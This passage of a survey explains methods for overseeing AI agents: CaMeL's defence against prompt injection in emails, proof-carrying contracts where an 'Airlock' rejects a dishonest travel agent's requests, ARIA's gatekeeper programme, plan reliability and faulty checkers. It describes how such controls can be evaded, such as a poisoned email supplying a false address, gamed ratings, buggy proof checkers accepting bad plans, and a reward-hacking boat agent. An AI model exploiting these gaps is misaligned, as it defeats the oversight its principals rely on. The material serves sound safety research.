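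CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses this idea. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how the system works. Suppose a user asks an agent to forward the latest invoice to the accountant named in it:

1. One language model sees only the user's request and writes the plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. The program finds the email, extracts the accountant's address, and sends the invoice there.
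2. An interpreter runs the program. When it needs information from the email, it asks a second language model, which can't call any tools or give instructions to the first.
3. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

An attacker who controls the email can't add a step to the program, but could still get the second model to return a false address. The labels help because they show that the address came from an email. A policy could then refuse to send invoices to any address that isn't in the user's contacts.

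CaMeL checks its policies during the run, so it may stop halfway through a task. Since the program is complete before the run begins, a tool could in principle check it in advance. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that even CaMeL's restricted version of Python makes this difficult. A variable can change from a number to text, an error can make the program jump to a different section, and a program can inspect its own structure. A simpler language would make such checks easier, as with the restricted languages for plans with loops. CaMeLoT proposes combining CaMeL with temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, to verify plans before they run.

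This protection makes the agent less flexible. If the user asks the agent to do whatever a colleague's next email requests, the first model can't write the plan, because the plan depends on the email's text, which that model must not see.

### A proof for each action

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), the agent chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one, but it must prove that the action keeps certain conditions true.

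In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to organise a three-night trip and a visa. The family can't inspect the agent, which may favour hotels that pay the agency a commission. The contract sets three conditions that must hold at all times:

- Travel commitments, including fees, total at most 2,000 euros.
- The passport goes only to the designated consulate.
- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. An AI model that both sides agreed on beforehand gives the ratings.

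The agency earns 300 euros once the hotels are booked for all three nights and the visa has arrived. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the 300 euros back.

The agent can act only through a program called the Airlock, which holds the passport and the 300 euros. Every tool call has to include a proof in Lean. Like the receiving computer in proof-carrying code, the Airlock itself generates the statement that the agent must prove, which is called the obligation. Let v be what the agent can see, and let C(s) mean that state s satisfies the contract's conditions. D(s, s′) means that, according to the tool's model, this call can lead from state s to state s′, either during the call or at the end. The obligation is then:

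For every state s that looks like v and satisfies C(s), there is at least one s′ with D(s, s′), and every such s′ satisfies C(s′).

At least one s′ must exist because, if the model listed no outcomes for a call, the claim that all its outcomes are acceptable would be true for lack of counterexamples. The Airlock would then run the call without any information about its outcome.

The agent in the example tries several things, some of them dishonest:

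| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission | rejected | it has no rating |
| Get a rating for Belvedere | 5 | asking for a rating breaks no condition |
| Ask again for a better rating | 5 | the first rating stays on record |
| Get a rating for Hotel Aurora | 8 | |
| Book Aurora for night 1, at most 900 euros | booked | all conditions still hold |
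| Send the passport to an address from an email | rejected | the address is not the consulate's |
| Collect the 300 euros | rejected | the visa is still pending |
| Collect the 300 euros after the bookings are complete and the visa has arrived | paid | the goal is proved |

In the tool's model, the Aurora booking adds at most 900 euros to the commitments, including fees. Nothing has been spent so far, so the total stays below 2,000. The rating is high enough, and the call doesn't involve the passport. After this booking, the agent could prove that another one for 1,100 euros is acceptable, but not one for 1,101.

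The Airlock rejects both calls because their obligations are false, so no valid proof exists. It doesn't need to detect the commission or the attack in the email. The Airlock also protects the agency, because it releases the money once the agency's agent proves that the goal has been reached, and the family can't refuse to pay.

The agent must prove that its action is safe for every possible value of what it can't see. If the contract hid the running total from the agent, a booking would have to be safe for every total up to 2,000 euros. No booking that costs money could pass, because the total might already be 2,000 euros.

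The world can also change while the agent looks for a proof. During this time, the Airlock takes regular control steps, in which it waits, corrects a problem or ends the contract. The agent states how many of these steps may pass before its call runs, and its proof has to cover every change that could happen during them. A higher number gives the agent more time to find the proof but more cases to prove.

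### What the contract guarantees

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the conditions hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent sends. They have also formalised the framework in Lean. The guarantee depends on assumptions about everything except the agent's intentions:

| Assumption | How it could fail in the travel example | Needed for |
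|---|---|---|
| The proof checker is sound | Lean accepts a false proof | conditions hold in the records |
| The tool models cover everything that can happen | a hotel charges more than the agreed maximum | conditions hold in the records |
| The contract starts in a permitted state, and control steps keep it in one | the Airlock cancels a booking, and the fee breaks the budget | conditions hold in the records |
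| The Airlock works as specified | a modified version skips the check | conditions hold in the records |
| The records describe the real world correctly | the passport went to a different address from the one on record | safety in the real world |
| The conditions express the protection the family wants | the family forgot to include an important rule | safety in the real world |
| The agent has no other way to act | it books hotels over its own internet connection | the same guarantee for every agent |

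People can easily leave something out of a formal goal. The one in the paper requires a hotel booking for each of the three nights but doesn't specify where the hotels must be, so three hotels in three different countries would satisfy it. Ciliberto and colleagues give a similar example of a flight to one place and a hotel in another. They suggest that another AI system could look for absurd trips that satisfy the contract and show them to the family before anyone signs, but they haven't tested this.

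The hotel ratings raise the problem of human judgement from the last section again. The contract assumes the rating model's output is correct, so a hotel can tailor its description to get a higher rating than it deserves, and the proof would still be valid.

Ciliberto and colleagues argue that their method makes rules easier to write. Someone listing the permitted actions for a self-driving car has to work out every situation in which accelerating or steering could cause a crash. In a contract, they could write "no crash" and require the car to prove that each action is safe.

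This seems too optimistic for cars. The control steps must also preserve the conditions, starting from any state that satisfies them. A car one metre from a wall and travelling at 100 kilometres per hour hasn't crashed yet, but no control step can prevent the crash. The author would therefore need a stronger condition, such as "the car can still stop in time", which means finding an inductive invariant. The travel contract avoids this problem because the Airlock can safely do nothing while it waits.

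If one of the assumptions fails, people will want to know afterwards who checked what. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes proof-carrying output, where an AI system attaches to its answer a proof that the answer follows published rules. Before anyone acts on the answer, the user records a cryptographic commitment to the question, the rules, the answer, the proof, the version of the checker and the time. The record can't be changed later, and the user reveals the proof only if there is an audit. Avni and colleagues built working versions for tax calculations, rules for autonomous vehicles, and explanations of recommendations. Their method doesn't establish that the inputs are genuine, so the system can prove that it calculated someone's tax correctly even if that person signed a false statement of their income.

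### Certifying a policy against a world model

A controller for a power grid may have to act many times a second, which leaves little time for a new proof before each action. It makes more sense to check the controller's policy once, before anyone uses it.

Guaranteed safe AI, a framework that Dalrymple and colleagues published in 2024, takes this approach. Ciliberto and colleagues summarise it as a combination of a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. A contract has the same components, but its checker examines one action at a time and uses no information about the agent's policy.

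The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, set up its Safeguarded AI programme to develop these ideas. The programme's original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA also hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper, a system that verifies the AI's safety before use.

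In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's new plan from May 2026, Ammann gives an example of a specification for such systems. It limits how much a system may raise the probability of harm above what it would be if the system did nothing. Suppose a power grid has a 2% chance of a blackout in a given year without the controller. The specification might allow the controller to raise this to at most 2.1%. A fixed limit of 1% could be impossible to meet if storms cause most blackouts.

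The certificate could be a function like the one that bounded the walker's risk of falling off the cliff. People then mainly have to trust the specification and the world model, so Ammann wants tools that help them examine both. She also wants software that compares what happens in operation with the world model and raises an alarm if they don't match. The guarantee covers any event the model includes, even one that surprises the people in charge, but it no longer applies if the model is wrong.

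A certificate also applies only to the policy that the checker examined, so the company needs a new one if it retrains the controller. The Airlock can keep working with any agent because it does not rely on how the agent makes decisions.

ARIA changed the programme's direction in November 2025. It had planned to give £18 million to a team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper workflow, but its *Safeguarded AI* page now lists that part of the programme as cancelled. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general AI systems were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. He had also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be selected.

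The 2026 plan moves the money to open-source tools for formal modelling and proof, with cybersecurity as the first application. Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, says a second reason for the change is that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely. Neither reason is a technical failure of the approach. But the programme has given up its most direct attempt to build a complete gatekeeper system, so evidence about whether one would work may take longer to arrive.

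### Surprises and dead ends

An agent that proves each action separately can follow every rule and still fail at its task. Suppose the travel agent books Hotel Aurora for the first two nights at 900 euros each. Both bookings pass the check, but the remaining 200 euros won't cover any suitable hotel. After 30 days, the Airlock returns the 300 euros it was holding, but the family may still have to pay 1,800 euros for two nights of a trip it can't take.

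A check of the whole plan could have exposed this before the first booking, if the prices were known. But if Aurora turns out to be full on the second night, the certified plan no longer works. The agent could prepare for this with a loop, such as "for each night, try the suitable hotels in order of price until one has a room". The plan then wouldn't need a separate branch for every combination of full hotels, and the checker could confirm that it works whenever at least one affordable hotel has a room each night.

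The contract can also prevent some dead ends. Suppose a fourth condition requires at least 400 euros to remain for each unbooked night. After the first booking for 900 euros, the agent has 1,100 left and must keep 400 for the third night. The Airlock would reject a second booking for 900 and accept one for up to 700. The agent could still fail, because there may be no hotel room available for 400 euros on the third night. Guaranteeing success would require something like a firm reservation for that night.

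| Design | When the check happens | If something unexpected happens | Can it promise that the agent reaches the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified plan | once, before the first action | the agent stops and submits a new plan, unless the old one covers the case | yes, if the certificate includes the goal |
| Proof for each action | before every action | the agent chooses another action and proves that it is safe | no, unless the conditions keep the goal within reach |
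| Certified policy | once, before use | the policy continues if the world model includes the event | yes, often with a stated probability |

The certificates that Liu Yanglet and colleagues describe show only that a plan is permitted, so they would need an extra component to guarantee that it will succeed. Proof-carrying plans do include the goal.

An overseer could also combine the methods. The agent would first submit a whole plan, which would reveal foreseeable dead ends. The Airlock would then check each action, so the agent could depart from the plan if something unexpected happened without breaking any conditions. The agent would have to write more proofs, but many from the original plan would still apply.

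Little is known about how well agents would cope with such requirements. Neither Liu Yanglet and colleagues nor Ciliberto and colleagues report how often an agent finds the proofs it needs, how long this takes, or how many harmless actions the checker rejects. Ciliberto and colleagues say that future tests should measure all three, as well as how many tasks the agent completes, since a system that rejected every action would otherwise look perfectly safe.

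The closest evidence is the experiment in which GPT-5.6-Sol proved generalised plans correct in Lean. It nearly always succeeded, but took minutes per domain. Most proofs in the travel example should be much easier, since they only compare a few numbers or look up an address. Conditions that are harder to prove could be a problem, because a hotel room may be gone before the agent finishes its proof.

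## How plan length, checking cost and reliability trade off

An agent is more likely to fail on a longer plan. If each step goes wrong independently with probability e, all N steps succeed with probability (1 − e)^N. If e is 1 in 1,000, a 100-step plan succeeds 90% of the time, a 1,000-step plan 37% of the time, and a 10,000-step plan about once in 22,000 attempts. The 20-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 1,048,575 moves, so a 90% chance of finishing it without a mistake requires an error rate of about one in ten million per move.

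*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) solves this formula for the task length at which the success rate drops to 50%. That length is 69 steps if 1% of steps go wrong, 693 if 0.1% do, and 6,931 if 0.01% do. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore lets the agent complete plans ten times longer at the same success rate, even though the gain looks small in a test of single steps.

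### How execution degrades with length

Real errors are often not independent. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. They gave language models a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model had to add the number for a given word to a running total. Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of the runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, more than half of the runs would still have had no mistakes after 68 turns.

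The models became less accurate as the runs went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with made-up histories that contained a chosen share of errors. Even after a history without errors, the models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text caused some of the decline. The more errors the history contained, the worse they did. Errors in the history also made larger models less accurate, but not models that reason before they answer. Given many words at once, GPT-5 could execute over 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432 (both are 2025 models).

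Errors that depend on each other can also make a plan more reliable than the formula predicts, as *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) points out. Suppose a tax calculation has five steps and each is right in 90% of cases. If the errors are independent, all five are right in 59% of cases. This rises to 90% if the errors all occur in the same difficult cases, and falls to 50% if no two errors ever occur in the same case.

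METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI agents, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In January 2026, METR estimated that this horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. An older set of tasks had given a doubling time of 165 days, and switching to the new set raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55%, so the figures for single models are uncertain. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

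A 50% success rate is too low for most plans that need oversight. If the chance of failure per minute were constant, an agent with a 16-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of only 14 minutes at 99%. The chance isn't constant, so this is a rough estimate.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a language model complete the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi. Their system, MAKER, works like this:

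1. Each move gets its own call to the model. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position.
2. The model answers with the next move and the position after it. MAKER discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format.
3. MAKER repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
4. The position in the winning answer goes into the next prompt.

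The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before it answers. It got roughly one move in 1,000 wrong. If the votes are independent and all the wrong votes go to the same answer, the wrong answer wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − e)/e)^k). With e = 0.001, this gives:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of choosing a wrong move | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
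|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

With a required lead of three, MAKER made every move correctly, using at least 3.1 million calls. The necessary lead grows very slowly with the length of the plan. For 64 disks, a lead of seven would be enough for a 90% chance of success, but the agent would need about 130 quintillion calls.

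MAKER needs to ask for one move at a time. If each call had to produce 10,000 moves, only one answer in 22,000 would be entirely correct, and MAKER would need an enormous number of calls before any answer gained a lead.

The prompt gave the model the plan, which was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if it hadn't just moved that disk, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a post by the company behind the research, describes the result as "flawless execution of a known plan". Because the researchers knew the right answer at every step, they could measure the error rate in advance and choose k accordingly.

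Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program can follow the same rule almost instantly. They chose the puzzle because it is a clean test of execution. For an overseer, their method is more relevant to jobs where the procedure is known but each step needs a language model, such as sorting a million letters by subject.

Voting also provides no certificate. It works only if the model rarely makes the same mistake twice. In a trial with 10,000 moves, two runs never got the same move wrong. In the full run, however, one move took 18 votes. Disk 13 was alone on a peg, and the model sometimes moved it onto a peg that had disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 on top, because it had read the list of disks from the wrong end.

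Discarding suspicious answers helped with these repeated mistakes. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time. When the researchers kept long and badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than expected by chance.

### Steps where voting makes things worse

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried the same approach on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two groups of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. With n pieces in each group, the puzzle takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The prompt again contained the best strategy. Most moves were easy for the models, but once each group had 12 pieces, OpenAI's o4-mini got a few moves wrong more than half the time.

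Voting reduces reliability when a wrong answer is more likely than the right one. Suppose the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The right answer wins 23% of the time if the winner needs a lead of three votes, but only 1.7% of the time if it needs a lead of ten. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) proves more generally that, as the number of independent votes grows, voting almost certainly succeeds if the right answer is the most likely one and almost certainly fails if a wrong answer is more likely.

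With 12 pieces in each group, the puzzle takes only 168 moves, but a few hard steps can make a plan less reliable than a million easy ones. Working one move at a time, o4-mini never solved the puzzle without voting and solved it in 16% of runs with voting. Pushkin and Abbé's own method raised this to 56%. When the model's answers disagree, the method has it predict eight moves ahead, which can reveal that a move leads to trouble.

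Different moves were hard for different models, so an overseer could have several models vote. Mistakes can also be systematic. When Su and colleagues had models play the Tower of Hanoi one move at a time, the models' choices moved further from both the best moves and random moves as the number of disks grew.

AI reviewers can share weaknesses too. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models this with nine voters that sometimes all face the same source of confusion. Suppose each of nine reviewers is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 0.09% of cases. If instead something confuses them all in 1% of cases, and each is then wrong 90% of the time, the majority is wrong in 1.1% of all cases. Adding reviewers cannot bring this below 1%. *DIANOIA* (2026) derives a similar lower limit for reviewers with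 related errors.

### Ways to spend a checking budget

Suppose the 20-disk plan contains one illegal move. The overseer could check every move, check a random sample, or ask for macros and check how their parts fit together:

| What the overseer checks | Number of checks | Chance of finding the illegal move |
|---|---|---|
| every move | 1,048,575 | 100% |
| a small random sample | 1,000 | 0.1% |
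| a very large random sample | 1,038,090 | 99% |
| macros | 108 | 100% |

The overseer has to sample 99% of the steps to have a 99% chance of catching a single bad one, so sampling saves almost no work. If the steps were encoded as a probabilistically checkable proof, a small sample would be enough, but the agent would have to simulate the whole plan first.

Sampling works much better when errors are common. If 1% of the steps are bad, 459 random checks have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. Sampling suits jobs where a few mistakes are acceptable, like sorting letters. If only some steps can do serious harm, the overseer can check all of those and sample the rest.

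A random sample with no errors shows that errors are rare but doesn't rule them out. After 3,000 random checks without an error, the overseer can be 95% confident that fewer than one step in 1,000 is bad, but the 20-disk plan could still contain a thousand bad moves. To show with the same confidence that an agent's error rate is below one in ten million, the overseer would have to see it take 30 million steps without a mistake, almost 30 times the length of the plan.

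If people or language models do the checking, their false alarms also add up. A checker that objects to one correct step in 1,000 would raise about 1,050 false alarms over the whole list of moves. Over the 108 macro checks, it would have about a 90% chance of raising none.

### When the world model is slightly wrong

If the world model is slightly wrong, the overseer can still bound the extra risk. The bound uses the total variation distance, which for a single step is the largest difference between the model's probability and the true probability of any event. If this distance is at most d for every state and action, then over T steps the true probability of failure is at most T × d higher than the probability calculated from the model.

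To see why, we can imagine running the model and the real world side by side, with their outcomes matching as often as their probabilities allow. At each step, the outcomes diverge with probability at most d, so the chance that they diverge at any point in T steps is at most T × d. As long as they match, the plan fails in the real world only if it also fails in the model.

Suppose a certificate limits the risk of failure in the world model to one in a million, the plan has 1,000 steps, and the model's error per step, d, is 0.0001. The bound on the real risk is then 0.000001 + 1,000 × 0.0001, or about 10%. A stronger certificate would make almost no difference, because nearly all of the bound comes from the model's errors. d would have to be at most one in a billion for those errors to add no more than one in a million to the bound.

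This bound can be close to the truth. Suppose a robot arm drops one block in 10,000, the world model assigns drops zero probability, and a dropped block ruins the plan. A plan with 1,000 moves then fails 9.5% of the time. If the arm can pick the block up again, the bound is far too pessimistic. The value of d can also be hard to establish, because the agent may reach situations that nobody has measured.

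A bug in binary search shows how a proof can rest on a wrong model. Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle and then continuing in the correct half. Jon Bentley's 1980s book *Programming Pearls* included a version with a proof. In 2006, Joshua Bloch reported that this version, and the one he had written for the programming language Java, could fail on lists with more than about a billion entries. The proof had treated integers as unlimited, but the program found the middle by adding two positions, and the sum could exceed the largest number that Java's integers can hold.

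### Wrong specifications and faulty checkers

The specification can be wrong too. In 2016, OpenAI described an agent it had trained to get a high score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% higher than human players on average, but it didn't finish the race. A certificate that this policy gets a high score would have been correct but useless to anyone who wanted the boat to finish.

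Even verified software can fail because of what surrounds it. In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems, which run across several computers, and found 16 bugs even though all three systems had machine-checked proofs. The proofs relied on false assumptions, mostly about the interfaces between verified and unverified code. An AI agent has such an interface in the software that turns a certified plan into real commands.

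Proof checkers also have bugs. Sozeau and colleagues wrote in 2020 that people had found an average of one critical bug a year in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. If a checker wrongly accepts one bad plan in 1,000, an agent that submits 1,000 different bad plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted. The overseer can reduce this risk by limiting attempts or requiring two independently written checkers to agree.

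### Shorter proofs of weaker claims

The macro check is short and exact because a macro plan has an exact structure. A neural network that chooses an agent's actions usually has no such structure, so a shorter proof about it may support only a weaker claim.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured this trade-off. They trained 151 small networks to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to try them all and calculate each network's exact accuracy. The researchers then looked for cheaper proofs that the accuracy was at least a certain value. The table gives averages over all the networks:

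| Method | Computation needed | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| try every input | about 140 trillion operations | 99.9% |
| use the network's structure to test fewer inputs | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| also use simplified versions of its parts | about 2 million | 70.2% |

To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues first worked out how the networks solve the task. Each network attends most to the larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. If a network of this type is correct on certain simple inputs, which have at most three different numbers, it must also be correct on related inputs with four. The second method therefore tests only the simple inputs.

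The third method approximates some of the network's calculations and assumes that whatever the approximation leaves out reduces accuracy as much as possible. Better reasoning can strengthen such a proof without lengthening it. For example, a proof of about the same length guarantees only 34.9% accuracy without one trick for adding two quantities. The researchers could prove higher accuracy for networks that more closely matched their simplified descriptions.

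The main obstacle was that small errors add up in the proof. When the researchers approximated several parts of the network separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the total was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. The T × d bound for a wrong world model is pessimistic for the same reason. The errors may cancel out in practice, but the proof can rely on this only if somebody can show why they cancel.

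*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a general test of how well people understand a network, and cites Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) as further work with the method. The original experiment used only one-layer networks that solved a toy problem, so it gives little evidence about whether anyone could find short, strong proofs about a large language model.

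### The forms of plan compared

Using a compact form can make the agent less accurate as well as take more effort, as with the legibility tax on maths solutions. The table compares the forms of plan and evidence covered so far. Its last column leaves out the world model and the specification, which have to be right in every case except debate, where people judge the plan directly.

| Form | Length of the description | Checker's cost | Prover's cost | What else the overseer must trust |
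|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit plan | one entry per action | simulates every action | finding the plan | the plan validator |
| Macro plan | short if the plan repeats itself | polynomial in the length of the description | finding the repetition | the macro checker |
| Program with a proof | can stay the same for tasks of any size | checks the proof once, then tests whether each task fits | finding invariants and writing the proof | the proof checker |
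| Certificate covering every outcome | from one line to many gigabytes | polynomial in the certificate's length for suitable forms | often a complete search | the certificate checker |
| Risk certificate | a formula, a network or one number per state | tests an inequality for every state or region | finding the function | the verifier's arithmetic |
| Interactive proof | short messages | polynomial | often exponential | that the prover can't predict the questions |
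| Succinct argument | grows slowly with the plan's length | grows slowly with the plan's length | simulating and encoding every step | the cryptography and any setup data |
| Debate | a full argument, of which the judge reads a small part | human judgements of the disputed points | writing the argument, plus a second system to attack it | the judge and the second system's ability to find flaws |
| Proof for each action | one proof per action | checks a proof before every action | finding a proof before every action | the gatekeeper, and that the agent can't act without it |
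| Steps chosen by vote | one entry per step, without a certificate | counts the votes | several model calls per step | that the model rarely repeats a mistake |
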